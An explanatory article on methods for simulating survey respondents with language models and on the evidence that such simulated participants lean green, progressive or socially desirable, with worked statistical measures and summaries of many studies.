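# Value biases in survey participants simulated by language models

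## Simulated survey participants and how a bias in them is measured

A simulated participant is a language model that a researcher prompts to answer a survey or experiment as a described person would. A silicon sample is a set of simulated participants that matches the make-up of a human population. Some researchers build each simulated participant from one real person's earlier answers or interview, and expect this "digital twin" to predict that person's responses. Simulated participants appeal to researchers mostly because they save time and money. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes uses ranging from pretesting a study design to replacing human subjects entirely, including when people are hard to reach or a questionnaire is too long for most respondents to complete.

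Simulated participants often answer differently from the people they stand in for, and in many studies they appear more environmentalist, more progressive, more generous or more respectable. Researchers dispute how general this pattern is, what causes it and how much harm it does. Part of the dispute is about measurement, because the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on what the researcher asked the model for, how they extracted the answer and which statistic they computed.

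Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2022; final version in *Political Analysis*, February 2023). They wrote a short backstory for each of thousands of real respondents to American surveys, had GPT-3 continue it, and compared the results with the respondents' own answers. GPT-3's average probability of a Republican presidential vote was 0.391 against 0.404 among the humans for 2012, 0.432 against 0.477 for 2016, and 0.472 against 0.412 for 2020. The errors were small, leaning Democratic in 2012 and 2016 and Republican in 2020.

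### From persona to survey result

The method has changed little since then. It starts with the persona, a description of a person that goes into the prompt. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person: "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." Later studies more often address the model directly. *More Is Not More* (2026) uses five levels of persona detail, from no persona (just "You are a helpful assistant") through an occupation alone to a named 34-year-old schoolteacher in Atlanta.

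The prompt gives the persona first, then the question and its answer options, usually in the wording of the original survey, and an instruction about format. The researcher records the answer and starts afresh with the next persona. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, a white paper for the survey firm Verasight, describes about the simplest possible version, in which the model answers one question once for each of 1,500 personas, with the options in random order. The tally of those answers is the survey result.

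Other researchers put the same question to the same persona many times. A language model writes by drawing each next token (a word or piece of a word) from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. These researchers hope the answers will vary as real people's do, since people who fit a description such as "conservative white man, aged 45" don't agree about everything.

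Argyle and colleagues also gave the method its statistical rationale. Write B for a person's background and V for an answer. The share of a population giving that answer is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

A model's training text over-represents some kinds of people, so the model's implicit distribution of backgrounds, P(B), is wrong. The researcher replaces it with the backgrounds of a representative human sample, and the model supplies only P(V | B), the way people of a given background answer. Any bias that remains in a properly matched silicon sample must therefore come from the model's picture of how each kind of person answers, or from the procedure used to elicit those answers, rather than from the wrong mix of people.

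The procedure leaves many choices to the researcher. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tests four that have no standard setting: which model to use, what temperature or amount of reasoning to set, how much demographic detail to include, and how to present the survey's scales.

### Base models and alignment tuning

The same model can exist at different stages of training, so researchers have to choose a stage as well as a model. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Argyle's group, describes these stages for social scientists. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text across trillions of tokens, most of them from the internet and only lightly curated. The goal is to match the distribution of that text, including its prejudice and misinformation.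 A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues documents, so to get a survey answer from one, a researcher has to write the beginning of a document, such as an interview transcript, in which an answer would naturally come next.

Alignment tuning, also called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), including examples that teach it to refuse unsafe or offensive requests. Evaluators, usually people, then compare responses to the same query, and further training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. The best-known technique for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lyman and colleagues describe the effect as "skewing the model toward the values and goals of the human evaluators". Alignment tuning is therefore an obvious possible cause of any value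 bias, although text from the internet is biased too.

Base and tuned models have nearly opposite strengths for building a silicon sample. According to Lyman and colleagues, tuned models follow instructions and take on a persona more readily, but their answers vary less, and their probabilities no longer track the frequencies in the training text. They may also refuse to answer, or lecture. In practice the choice is limited because the leading companies do not release the base versions of their strongest models.

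### Opinion, impersonation and estimate

If a survey asks how worried the respondent is about climate change, a researcher can use that question to get at least three different things from a model, and researchers have often conflated them.

To measure the model's own opinion, or whatever stands in for an opinion, researchers use a prompt that assigns no character. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) includes a condition in which the model "responds as itself", and then adds a label for the user's political identity, a statement of the user's view, or both. Even a measurement of the model's own opinion needs a prompt without hints about who is asking.

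A model can also answer in character. If the prompt describes a retired rancher in Wyoming, the model answers as the rancher. If the prompt asks for a survey response but contains nothing about the person, the output is the default answer. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) obtained default answers by using an identical prompt for every respondent, which they call an empty persona. Default answers are a good reference point because the model's answers will stay close to them when a persona has little effect.

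Finally, the researcher can ask the model to estimate what percentage of Americans would choose each option. This is a factual question, so a model could get it right regardless of how it would answer for itself, just as a competent pollster of any party can predict an election.

Evidence about one of these doesn't carry over to the others. A chatbot that gives progressive opinions when asked for its own may still simulate a conservative well, and a model that estimates public opinion very accurately may simulate everyone badly. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, argue that much of the conflict among published results comes from confusing answers in character, which they call emulation, with estimates. They compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation. They measured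 error by total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of shares match perfectly and 1 when they don't overlap. In character, the largest base model, with 32 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.274, and its tuned version 0.427. The tuned version was more accurate when both estimated the population's answers, with an error of 0.185 against 0.223. In the other two pairs, the base model was also more accurate in character, but one pair was nearly tied on estimates.

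To explain why tuning would help with one task and hurt the other, Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model always plays the assistant first, so a simulated rancher is an assistant's impression of a rancher, with much of the variety lost. They also allow that tuning may simply make output less random, with no character involved. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

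### Three ways of reading an answer

Researchers measure a model's survey responses using first-token probabilities, sampled answers or stated percentages, and these methods can give very different results for the same model.

The first-token method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before it writes anything. If the answer options are lettered, the researcher treats the probabilities of A to E as the distribution of answers, without sampling. Argyle and colleagues obtained their vote shares in much this way, from the probability that GPT-3 would complete "I voted for" with one candidate or the other. The method takes little computation but is fiddly. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had to add together the probabilities of different tokens for the same candidate, such as "donald" and "Tru". They also note that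 many commercial services report only the most likely tokens, so some options may have no reported probability. The first token also reveals little about the choice if the model is about to write "My answer is".

A less visible problem arises when a model puts almost no probability on the answer options. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports an untrained baseline whose raw probabilities for the options summed to nearly zero. Total variation distance is then about 0.5 whatever the human answers were, which looks like a moderate error even though the model has effectively given no answer. When the same study instead grouped 100 generated answers per question and rescaled the shares to sum to one, about 30 percent of questions had no overlap with the human answers.

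With sampled answers, the model writes an answer repeatedly and the researcher counts the results. This is the closest method to running a survey, but it works only if the answers vary. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put questions from Pew surveys to OpenAI's GPT-4o under a range of personas, 50 times for each pairing of persona and question. In 57 percent of the pairings, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. The problem also appeared in tasks that didn't involve opinions. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when told to produce one option 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, it produced the first every time. Raising the temperature does not really fix this. In some tests, the model favored one option so strongly that recovering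 a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the service allows a maximum of 2.

Alignment tuning moves a model's output further from the requested distribution. Jang and colleagues measured this in OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training. The average distance from the requested distribution was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 in the final model.

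The researcher can instead ask the model to state the percentage of answers each option would get. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Even with the coin's true odds in the prompt, the model's first-token probabilities for heads and tails were far off, whereas its stated percentages came close, as did a run of 30 flips written in one response. On the full benchmark of opinion and book-preference questions, GPT-4's average error was 0.550 from first-token probabilities, 0.278 from runs of 30 answers and 0.229 from stated percentages. A blind guess that gives every option an equal share scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did much worse than a blind guess when measured by first-token probabilities and clearly better when measured by the other two methods.

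Later work supports this. Jang and colleagues cut the error on their Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.22 by asking for the distribution in a single call. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that stated distributions were the best single method across 66 countries of the World Values Survey, and Ahnert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after 32 million simulated responses. But when a model estimates percentages for a whole country, the study no longer has simulated participants. Ahnert and colleagues kept theirs by asking for a distribution for each persona separately. A researcher who needs individual records, for instance to see how one attitude relates to another, can't use the national estimate instead.

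### One question, five measures

An invented example shows what the common measures detect. People and a silicon sample answer the same survey question, rating how worried they are about climate change on a five-point scale. The running totals in the table add up the shares from the top row down.

| Answer | Score | Human share | Simulated share | Human running total | Simulated running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
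| Not at all worried | 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Slightly worried | 2 | 15% | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Somewhat worried | 3 | 25% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Very worried | 4 | 30% | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Extremely worried | 5 | 20% | 15% | 100% | 100% |

The human mean is 3.35 and the simulated mean is 3.85. **Signed bias** is the simulated mean minus the human mean, here +0.50, with items scored so that a positive number always means a lean toward the same value position. If another item reads "the danger of climate change is exaggerated", agreement indicates the opposite position. Unless the researcher reverses that item's scores first, pro-environmental biases on the two items will cancel out in the average.

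Half a point means more on a question where people nearly agree than on one where they are scattered. **Glass's delta** allows for this by dividing the signed bias by the standard deviation (SD) of the human answers, the usual measure of their spread:

Δ = (simulated mean − human mean) / human SD = 0.50 / 1.24 ≈ 0.40.

The more familiar Cohen's d divides by a spread pooled from both groups. Peng and colleagues prefer Glass's version because the two groups may not have equal variance. In the example, the simulated SD is only 0.73, so pooling would raise the result from 0.40 to 0.49 with no change in either mean. When Peng and colleagues compared digital twins with their human originals, the means differed by 0.352 human SDs on average. That figure averages absolute values, so it shows the size of the differences but not their direction.

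The **ratio of standard deviations** is the simulated SD divided by the human SD, here 0.73 / 1.24 ≈ 0.59. A ratio below 1 indicates variance compression, meaning that simulated answers differ from one another less than people's answers do. Digital twins had the smaller spread on 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. Compression and lean are separate faults, but each can distort measurements of the other. In the example, 75 percent of simulated participants are very or extremely worried, compared with 50 percent of people, which looks like a large green lean. But only 15 percent of simulated participants are *extremely* worried, compared with 20 percent of people, so an analyst who reported only the top category would conclude that the simulated public was less worried than the real one.

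**Total variation distance** ignores means and compares the shares directly. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.05) = 0.30.

A score of 0.30 means that 30 percent of the simulated participants would have to change their answer to reproduce the human result. The measure does not reflect the direction of the error or the order of the options. Another silicon sample, with shares of 40, 15, 25, 10 and 10 percent, would also score 0.30, although its mean would be 2.35, one point below the human mean. An even 20 percent in each category would score 0.15, half the error of either silicon sample, even though it uses no information about the respondents. Careful studies therefore report the score of this equal-shares guess alongside the model's.

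**Wasserstein distance**, or earth mover's distance, does respect the order. It is the least total movement along the scale that would turn one distribution into the other, so an answer two steps off counts double. On a scale with equal steps it is the sum of the absolute gaps between the running totals:

0.10 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.60 steps.

Some authors divide the result by the length of the scale (four steps, which would give 0.15), so readers need to check whether each figure was divided this way before comparing figures from different papers.

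Wasserstein distance has no sign either, but comparing it with the signed bias helps show what kind of error the simulation makes. Of the 0.60 steps, 0.55 come from simulated answers that express too much worry and 0.05 from the missing extremes at the top. The difference between these is the signed bias of 0.50. The distance can never be smaller than the gap between the means. When the two are nearly equal, as here, most of the error is a shift in one direction. A large distance with a signed bias near zero would suggest that the simulated distribution has the wrong shape but no overall shift in either direction.

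Ahnert and colleagues use total variation for unordered options such as parties and Wasserstein distance for ordered scales, which seems sensible. The choice of distance can change a study's conclusion. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison, base models answering in character beat the equal-shares guess in 20 of 21 tests by Wasserstein distance but only 11 of 21 by total variation. Neither distance is enough to measure a value bias, though, and a study that reports only distances leaves open whether its simulated participants lean at all.

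### The tilt in the human answers

All of these measures treat the human survey as the truth, but people's answers aren't entirely accurate. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. People over-report voting, giving to charity and attending religious services, and they under-report drinking and prejudice. The evidence is especially direct for voting, because researchers can check answers against official turnout records, and some people who say they voted did not. The effect tends to be stronger when an interviewer is present than when people fill in a form alone. The size of the bias is much harder to establish for attitudes such as worry about climate change, because no official record of them exists.

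The bias of a silicon sample is added to the bias in people's own survey answers. Suppose that in the worked example people's frank answers would have averaged 3.15, and that the wish to seem concerned raised the survey mean to 3.35. The signed bias of the silicon sample is still +0.50, but its mean is 0.70 above the mean of the frank answers. Which number matters depends on the purpose. A firm that wants to save the cost of a survey needs the answers the survey would have produced, including the flattering ones. The signed bias understates the error for a government trying to predict how many households will pay for insulation, because that depends on what people actually feel.

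The signed bias can also be negative, as when simulated participants report less recycling than human respondents do. Their answers may still be closer to how much people actually recycle, but a comparison with survey answers alone can't show whether they are.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon* (2025) tests four ways of wording prompts so that simulated participants give fewer socially desirable answers, and it judges them by how close they bring the model's answers to those of human samples. But people also give socially desirable answers in surveys, so a prompt that succeeded completely by this standard would still leave simulated participants with as much of this bias as people have.

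## The case that simulated participants lean green and progressive

According to the simplest account of the bias in silicon samples, it always runs in the same direction, with simulated participants caring more about the environment than real people do, being more tolerant in matters of private life, and voting further to the left. On this account, language models give green and progressive answers without an assigned persona, and keep enough of this tendency when playing one to shift the results of a simulated survey. Researchers have plenty of evidence about the answers models give without a persona, but less about the answers they give in character, which matter more to anyone using a silicon sample.

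### Whose opinions the early models matched

The first large body of evidence came from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew polls to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, without assigning a persona, and compared the models' first-token probabilities with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. To score similarity, they divided the Wasserstein distance by the length of the answer scale, subtracted the result from 1, and averaged over all the questions, so identical sets of answers would score 1.

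Base models came closest to moderates, Protestants, Roman Catholics and people on lower incomes. The models OpenAI had tuned came closest to liberals, high earners, the well educated and people who weren't religious. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models. No model matched people over 65, widowed people or those who often attend religious services well.

The differences between groups were small. OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 for similarity to liberals and 0.661 for similarity to the very conservative, while the base model davinci scored 0.774 and 0.772. The tuned model was therefore closer to liberals, but it matched both groups less well than davinci did. One reason is that it usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. It put that much on approving of Joe Biden, for example, and no large group of real liberals is that united.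 On religion, the same model was closer to conservatives.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether describing a group to the model would fix the mismatch. On 500 contentious questions, they introduced each of 22 groups in three ways and kept whichever worked best for each question. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the group they were playing, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups that a model had matched worst were still matched less well than others. This was early evidence that the lean persists when a model is asked to play a group, although the models tested are now obsolete.

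### What newer models answer for themselves

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models 17 questions from a German government survey of environmental awareness, which 2,552 people answered in 2024. Seven questions measure feeling, such as worry about the conditions future generations will inherit. The other ten measure thinking, such as the belief that more environmental protection means a better quality of life for everyone. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10.

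Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both feeling and thinking, and only four scored below it on both. The green lean was usually mild, with 22 models within one standard deviation of the public average. Both Grok models, from Elon Musk's xAI, were among the six lowest. Otherwise, Kunkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's score and its size, release date or country of origin.

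Most of this study measures the models' own answers rather than their ability to simulate Germans. The prompt instructed each model to judge the statements by the best information available to it. Because some of the statements are partly factual, part of the green score may reflect knowledge rather than values. For example, anyone who knows the climate science will reject the claim that much of the talk about the consequences of climate change is greatly exaggerated, whatever their values. The prompt also mentioned that the user lived in a large German city, which is a small hint about who was asking.

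The models' answers to questions about money don't fit a simple green lean. When Kunkel and colleagues asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, most models named a price between 50 and 200 euros. The German Environment Agency puts the damage from that tonne at 300 euros. Eleven models named roughly 100 euros or less, not far from the 2025 average auction price of about 73 euros for a permit in the European Union's emissions trading system. A model that always chose the greenest answer would have named a much higher price. But there were no human answers to compare with, and ordinary Germans might have named an even lower price than the models did. Kunkel and colleagues also warn against reading much into the answers about money, because some changed by orders of magnitude when the wording of the question changed from billions to trillions.

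Models lean left more clearly when they cast their own votes. Ricciuti (2025), in *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, asked four models to vote in ten imaginary national elections, each between a left-wing and a right-wing candidate. Each model voted 100 times in each election, with the order of the names reversed half the time. The right-wing candidate clearly won only one of the 40 contests. In that one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred Giorgia Meloni to Elly Schlein in Italy by 70 votes to 21 and refused to choose nine times. The left-wing candidate won most of the others, and the rest were ties or mostly refusals.

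Ricciuti had no sample of voters to compare with, and some of the pairings were lopsided. The right-wing candidates included Marine Le Pen in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, whom many conservatives would also reject. The German pairing is stronger evidence because both candidates led mainstream parties. All four models chose Olaf Scholz over Friedrich Merz nearly every time they expressed a preference, although Merz's party had comfortably beaten Scholz's in February 2025.

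Two other studies from 2025 found the same lean by comparing models' answers with German parties' positions. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, three models agreed most with the Greens, at 79 percent on average, followed by the Left Party and the Social Democrats at about 76 percent. Every model in *Large Means Left* was closer to left-leaning parties than to right-leaning ones, and larger models leaned further left. Kunkel and colleagues found no such effect of model size on environmental attitudes.

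### Whether the lean survives in character

The German environmental survey sorts the public into five attitude types. The "committed" demand stricter policies and join environmental initiatives, the "individually sustainable" focus on their own daily lives, and the "ambivalent" see the problems but doubt strong policies. A "populist opposition" and a "neoliberal opposition" reject environmental policy or partly deny climate change. Kunkel and colleagues gave three models descriptions of these types and compared the models' answers with those of the real groups.

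When simulating either kind of opponent, the models expressed less environmental feeling, but their scores for thinking did not always fall. This roughly fits the green account, which predicts that a model will tone down the emotion but keep some of the beliefs. Across the five types, the average distance from the real group on feeling and thinking combined ranged from 1.95 points for Grok 4.1 to 2.29 for GPT-5.2. This distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the simulated types were too green overall. The prompts also described each type in the first person, as in "I find the fear many people have of climate change exaggerated." A model could easily treat this as a remark by its user and answer to please that user instead of answering as the user would.

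Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, studied answers in character on a far larger scale, with about a million personas and six open models. Their concern was a common shortcut. Many researchers and firms have no detailed records of real people, so they ask a language model to write the personas. Li and colleagues compared four tiers with increasing amounts of model-written detail:

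| Tier | What the persona contains |
|---|---|
| Census | Age, sex, race, state and similar facts, drawn from US census data with no model involved |
| Objective | The census facts, plus income, education, occupation and the like, which a model picks from fixed lists |
| Subjective | All of this, plus attributes such as political affiliation and leisure interests in the model's own words |
| Descriptive | A free description of a person, which the model writes from the census facts |

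Li and colleagues drew 1,000 personas for each state and had a model choose the answer that best suited each one. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered for them, the census personas came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. The simulated vote moved left as the model wrote more of each persona, until every state voted Democratic. The same drift appeared in simulations of 2016 and 2020, even though the models had presumably seen those results in training. It persisted when each model answered for personas that the other models had written. The one exception was Yi-34B, a Chinese model that leaned substantially to the right.

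The sweep of every state probably exaggerates the underlying lean. Suppose a model gives each of 100 personas a 55 percent chance of voting Democratic but always reports the more likely choice. All 100 will vote Democratic. This kind of variance compression can turn a slight lean into a landslide, especially when the question has only two answers.

The experiment also shows that bias can enter when a model writes its own personas, because the model then determines much of the mix of backgrounds. Argyle and colleagues avoided this by taking the mix from real people. A model may start with the right number of 60-year-old men in Ohio but give too many of them liberal politics. The simulation could then produce the wrong election result even if it represented each persona perfectly.

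Li and colleagues looked for the same drift outside politics with 20 questions about climate, consumer choices, education, entertainment and technology. As the personas became more detailed, they increasingly preferred a more expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one without green features. They also became more likely to rate the liberal arts above science and engineering, and to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The shift between tiers shows that the details the model added push answers in a progressive direction. But these questions had no human ground truth, so the size of the error and the tier closest to the public are unknown.

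The more detailed personas were also more positive and more subjective, according to software that scores the tone of writing. The free descriptions often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues think this cheerfulness helps explain the skewed answers. This is plausible, but the detailed personas differed from the plain ones in many other ways, including how much political information they contained. Testing the idea would require personas that differ only in tone.

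Unlike the car question, a British study includes human answers for comparison. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 561 people chose between heating systems, and between different amounts of work to make their homes more energy-efficient. Each option was shown with its costs and other details. The researchers had four models predict these choices from various combinations of facts about each person. Whatever the combination, the models showed a clear bias against the gas boiler and against leaving the home as it was, and GPT-3.5 was the most biased.

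This is good evidence that simulated consumers lean green, but it has limits. GPT-3.5 was already old, and two of the other models were small. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, came much closer to the human distribution once the prompt included the person's earlier choices in the survey. But the human choices were hypothetical too, and Wang and colleagues note that such choices also have a social desirability bias, so the simulated participants may have been even further from what people would actually buy.

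A much newer model shows how far the lean depends on the question. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had GPT-6-sol answer for 640 Korean personas. Ninety percent put environmental protection ahead of economic growth, against 68 percent of Koreans in a national survey. On three other environmental questions, the results were nothing like this:

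- 43 percent of the personas preferred stronger penalties and enforcement to voluntary efforts, against 54 percent of the public.
- 3 percent put expanding renewable energy ahead of preparing for floods and heat waves, against 30 percent.
- 12 percent gave priority to solar and wind technology over recycling and waste technology, against 51 percent.

Only the question about growth involves a trade-off between the environment and another goal. The others offer a choice between environmental policies, so their results don't contradict a general green lean. But a researcher who expected simulated Koreans to overstate real Koreans' support for renewables would have corrected the results in the wrong direction.

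The evidence on voting in character is also mixed. When Ricciuti told the models to impersonate "a very stupid and ignorant person", GPT-4o mostly refused. The other three gave the right-wing candidate a clear win in 22 of their 30 contests, up from one. Impersonating a very intelligent and knowledgeable person changed the results much less. So a persona can overturn a model's left-wing default, but apparently by drawing on an unflattering stereotype of right-wing voters. Ricciuti did not test whether ordinary descriptions of education trigger the same association, but if they do, a simulated sample will exaggerate the political gap between graduates and everyone else.

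Models with a left-wing default can still predict real politicians' votes reasonably accurately. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) used short personas to predict how individual members voted, and reached a weighted F1 score of about 0.79. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Politicians tend to vote with their parties, though, so they are easier to predict than the public.

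One recent German study even found the opposite pattern. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model recommended a party to each person in a survey sample. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of them, though just under 15 percent had voted for it, and the Left Party to under 2 percent, far below that party's real share. People don't vote on policy alone, so advice and votes should differ somewhat. Still, a model that always pulled people to the left would hardly have recommended the AfD to about twice as many people as voted for it.

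### The direction of each error in Singapore

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) is one of the best tests of the progressive account because it reports the sign of every error. It compares GPT-5.4's answers with those of the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and values. Each persona contained 14 demographic facts about a real respondent, and the model answered 30 times for each persona. The model received the questions either in small separate batches ("slow" sampling) or all at once ("fast" sampling).

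The comparison covers 27 items, eight on the effects of immigration and 19 on whether some kind of conduct is justifiable. The simulated means had an average absolute error of 0.40 human standard deviations in slow sampling and 0.37 in fast sampling. The average was higher for the immigration items, at 0.60 and 0.47. The table lists every item with an error of at least half a standard deviation in either slow or fast sampling. Immigration items are scored from 0 to 2, where 2 is the most favorable, and conduct items from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

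| Item | Human mean | Simulated mean (slow) | Error in SDs (slow) | Error in SDs (fast) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration gives asylum to the persecuted | 0.52 | 1.76 | +1.51 | +0.96 | Pro-immigration |
| Immigration fills important jobs | 1.24 | 2.00 | +0.87 | +0.86 | Pro-immigration |
| Immigration strengthens cultural diversity | 1.20 | 1.94 | +0.85 | +0.83 | Pro-immigration |
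| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | −0.69 | −0.69 | Stricter |
| Immigration gives poor people a better life | 1.48 | 2.00 | +0.66 | +0.66 | Pro-immigration |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | +0.66 | +0.73 | More permissive |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | +0.56 | +0.27 | More permissive |
| Immigration does not increase crime | 1.04 | 1.51 | +0.55 | +0.05 | Pro-immigration |

Seven of the eight large errors were in the progressive direction. In slow sampling, the smaller errors on immigration were also favorable to immigration, so no errors cancelled out and the signed bias averaged +0.60 across the eight immigration items. In fast sampling, two small errors were unfavorable, and the signed average was +0.38.

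Some of these errors don't require any lean in values. The immigration items have only three answers (disagree, hard to say and agree), so the published means and standard deviations are enough to work out what share of people gave each one. About half of Singaporeans agreed that immigration fills important jobs, about half agreed that it strengthens diversity, and about two-thirds agreed that it gives poor people a better life. "Agree" was the most common answer to all three. A model that gives every persona the most common answer will have a mean that is too favorable, even without a lean toward immigration. GPT-5.4 came close to doing this, as nearly all of its personas agreed with all three statements.

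This explanation doesn't fit the asylum item, because more than two-thirds of Singaporeans disagreed with it. But Singapore has long had a policy of not accepting refugees. The human respondents may have been reporting a fact about their country, while the model gave an answer that would be true of immigration in many other places. The largest error in the study could therefore come mostly from gaps in the model's knowledge of Singapore.

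The answers on divorce and homosexuality are better evidence for a progressive lean. Both human means were below the middle of the scale, so exaggerating the public's leaning would have made the simulated participants too strict, but they were too permissive. In slow sampling, the simulated answers on homosexuality also kept about 70 percent of the human spread, more than on any other item, so the model was not just repeating one answer. Some of the gap may come from social desirability bias in the human answers, since interviewers questioned most people face to face.

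The smaller errors on private life mostly fit the same pattern. In slow sampling, the simulated Singaporeans were somewhat too accepting of abortion, euthanasia, prostitution and sex outside marriage, though they were too strict about suicide. The death penalty is a clearer exception, since they accepted it 0.23 standard deviations more than real Singaporeans did.

On all ten items about dishonesty or violence, from fare evasion to terrorism, simulated participants were stricter on average than real people in both versions. On seven of them, every simulated participant chose "never justifiable" every time. Real people's answers averaged higher because a minority were more lenient. Progressives and conservatives alike condemn bribery and wife-beating, so these errors could just as well come from a tendency to give respectable answers as from a progressive lean.

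## The case that simulated participants give socially desirable answers

A progressive lean does not explain why simulated Singaporeans were too strict about fare evasion and bribery, but another account of the bias does. On this account, language models favor the answer that makes a respondent look good, whichever party it suits. Concern for the environment and tolerance in private matters are respectable in many settings, so this account also predicts much of the evidence for a progressive lean. The two accounts make different predictions for questions with no obvious political side, such as how much the respondent drinks, whether they trust strangers and whether they share money.

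Political surveys can hardly separate social desirability bias from left-wing bias. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) labelled the socially desirable answer to nine questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. On health insurance, for example, they counted support for more government spending as desirable. They then checked how left-wing and right-wing respondents had answered. On all nine questions the desirable answer was also the more left-wing one, although the two sides differed only slightly on drug addiction and gender roles. If simulated participants give too many of these answers, either bias could explain the result.

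Survey researchers sometimes ask people what someone else would say, because people answer sensitive questions more frankly that way. When Chapala and colleagues asked how "this respondent" would answer, instead of putting the question to the persona directly, two of their three models gave the desirable answer less often. This is some evidence of socially desirable answering, since a lean toward a party should not depend on how the question is phrased. But the new wording also changes the task from playing a person to predicting one, which may explain the result. A preamble that encouraged sincere answers had no systematic benefit, which counts against the idea that models answer like people who fear being judged.

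### Personality tests in small and large batches

The best-known evidence comes from a test of the Big Five personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward negative feelings and vulnerability to stress). Most people would like to score low on neuroticism and high on the other four. These preferences have little to do with political party, so the test is well suited to studying social desirability.

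Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a test of 100 statements, each with a five-point scale. They put between 1 and 20 statements in each prompt and opened a new session for each batch so the model couldn't see earlier ones. The test's purpose is fairly obvious from twenty statements but hard to tell from one. GPT-4's scores changed as follows.

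| Trait | One statement per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. A shift of that size would move a person from the median to roughly the 88th percentile. The other models' scores moved less. Between batches of 1 and 10, the average shift ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. Among models from the same company, newer or larger ones usually showed larger shifts.

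Salecha and colleagues tested whether the models could recognize a personality survey by asking them where its statements came from. Given five statements chosen at random, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 did so about half the time, and their scores also shifted less than GPT-4's. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five test, its answers to single statements shifted about as much as they had when it saw five statements at once. This is the study's most important result because it shows that the shift doesn't require a long prompt.

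The shift could still have come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Agreeing with "I make friends easily" raises the extraversion score, so a model that agreed more often in longer batches would look more outgoing. Reversed statements help separate acquiescence from social desirability, because agreeing with "I don't make friends easily" lowers the score. If acquiescence fully explained the shift, a test made entirely of reversed statements would have moved GPT-4's scores in the undesirable direction on every trait except neuroticism. Instead, the bias shrank to 0.54 standard deviations but kept its original direction.

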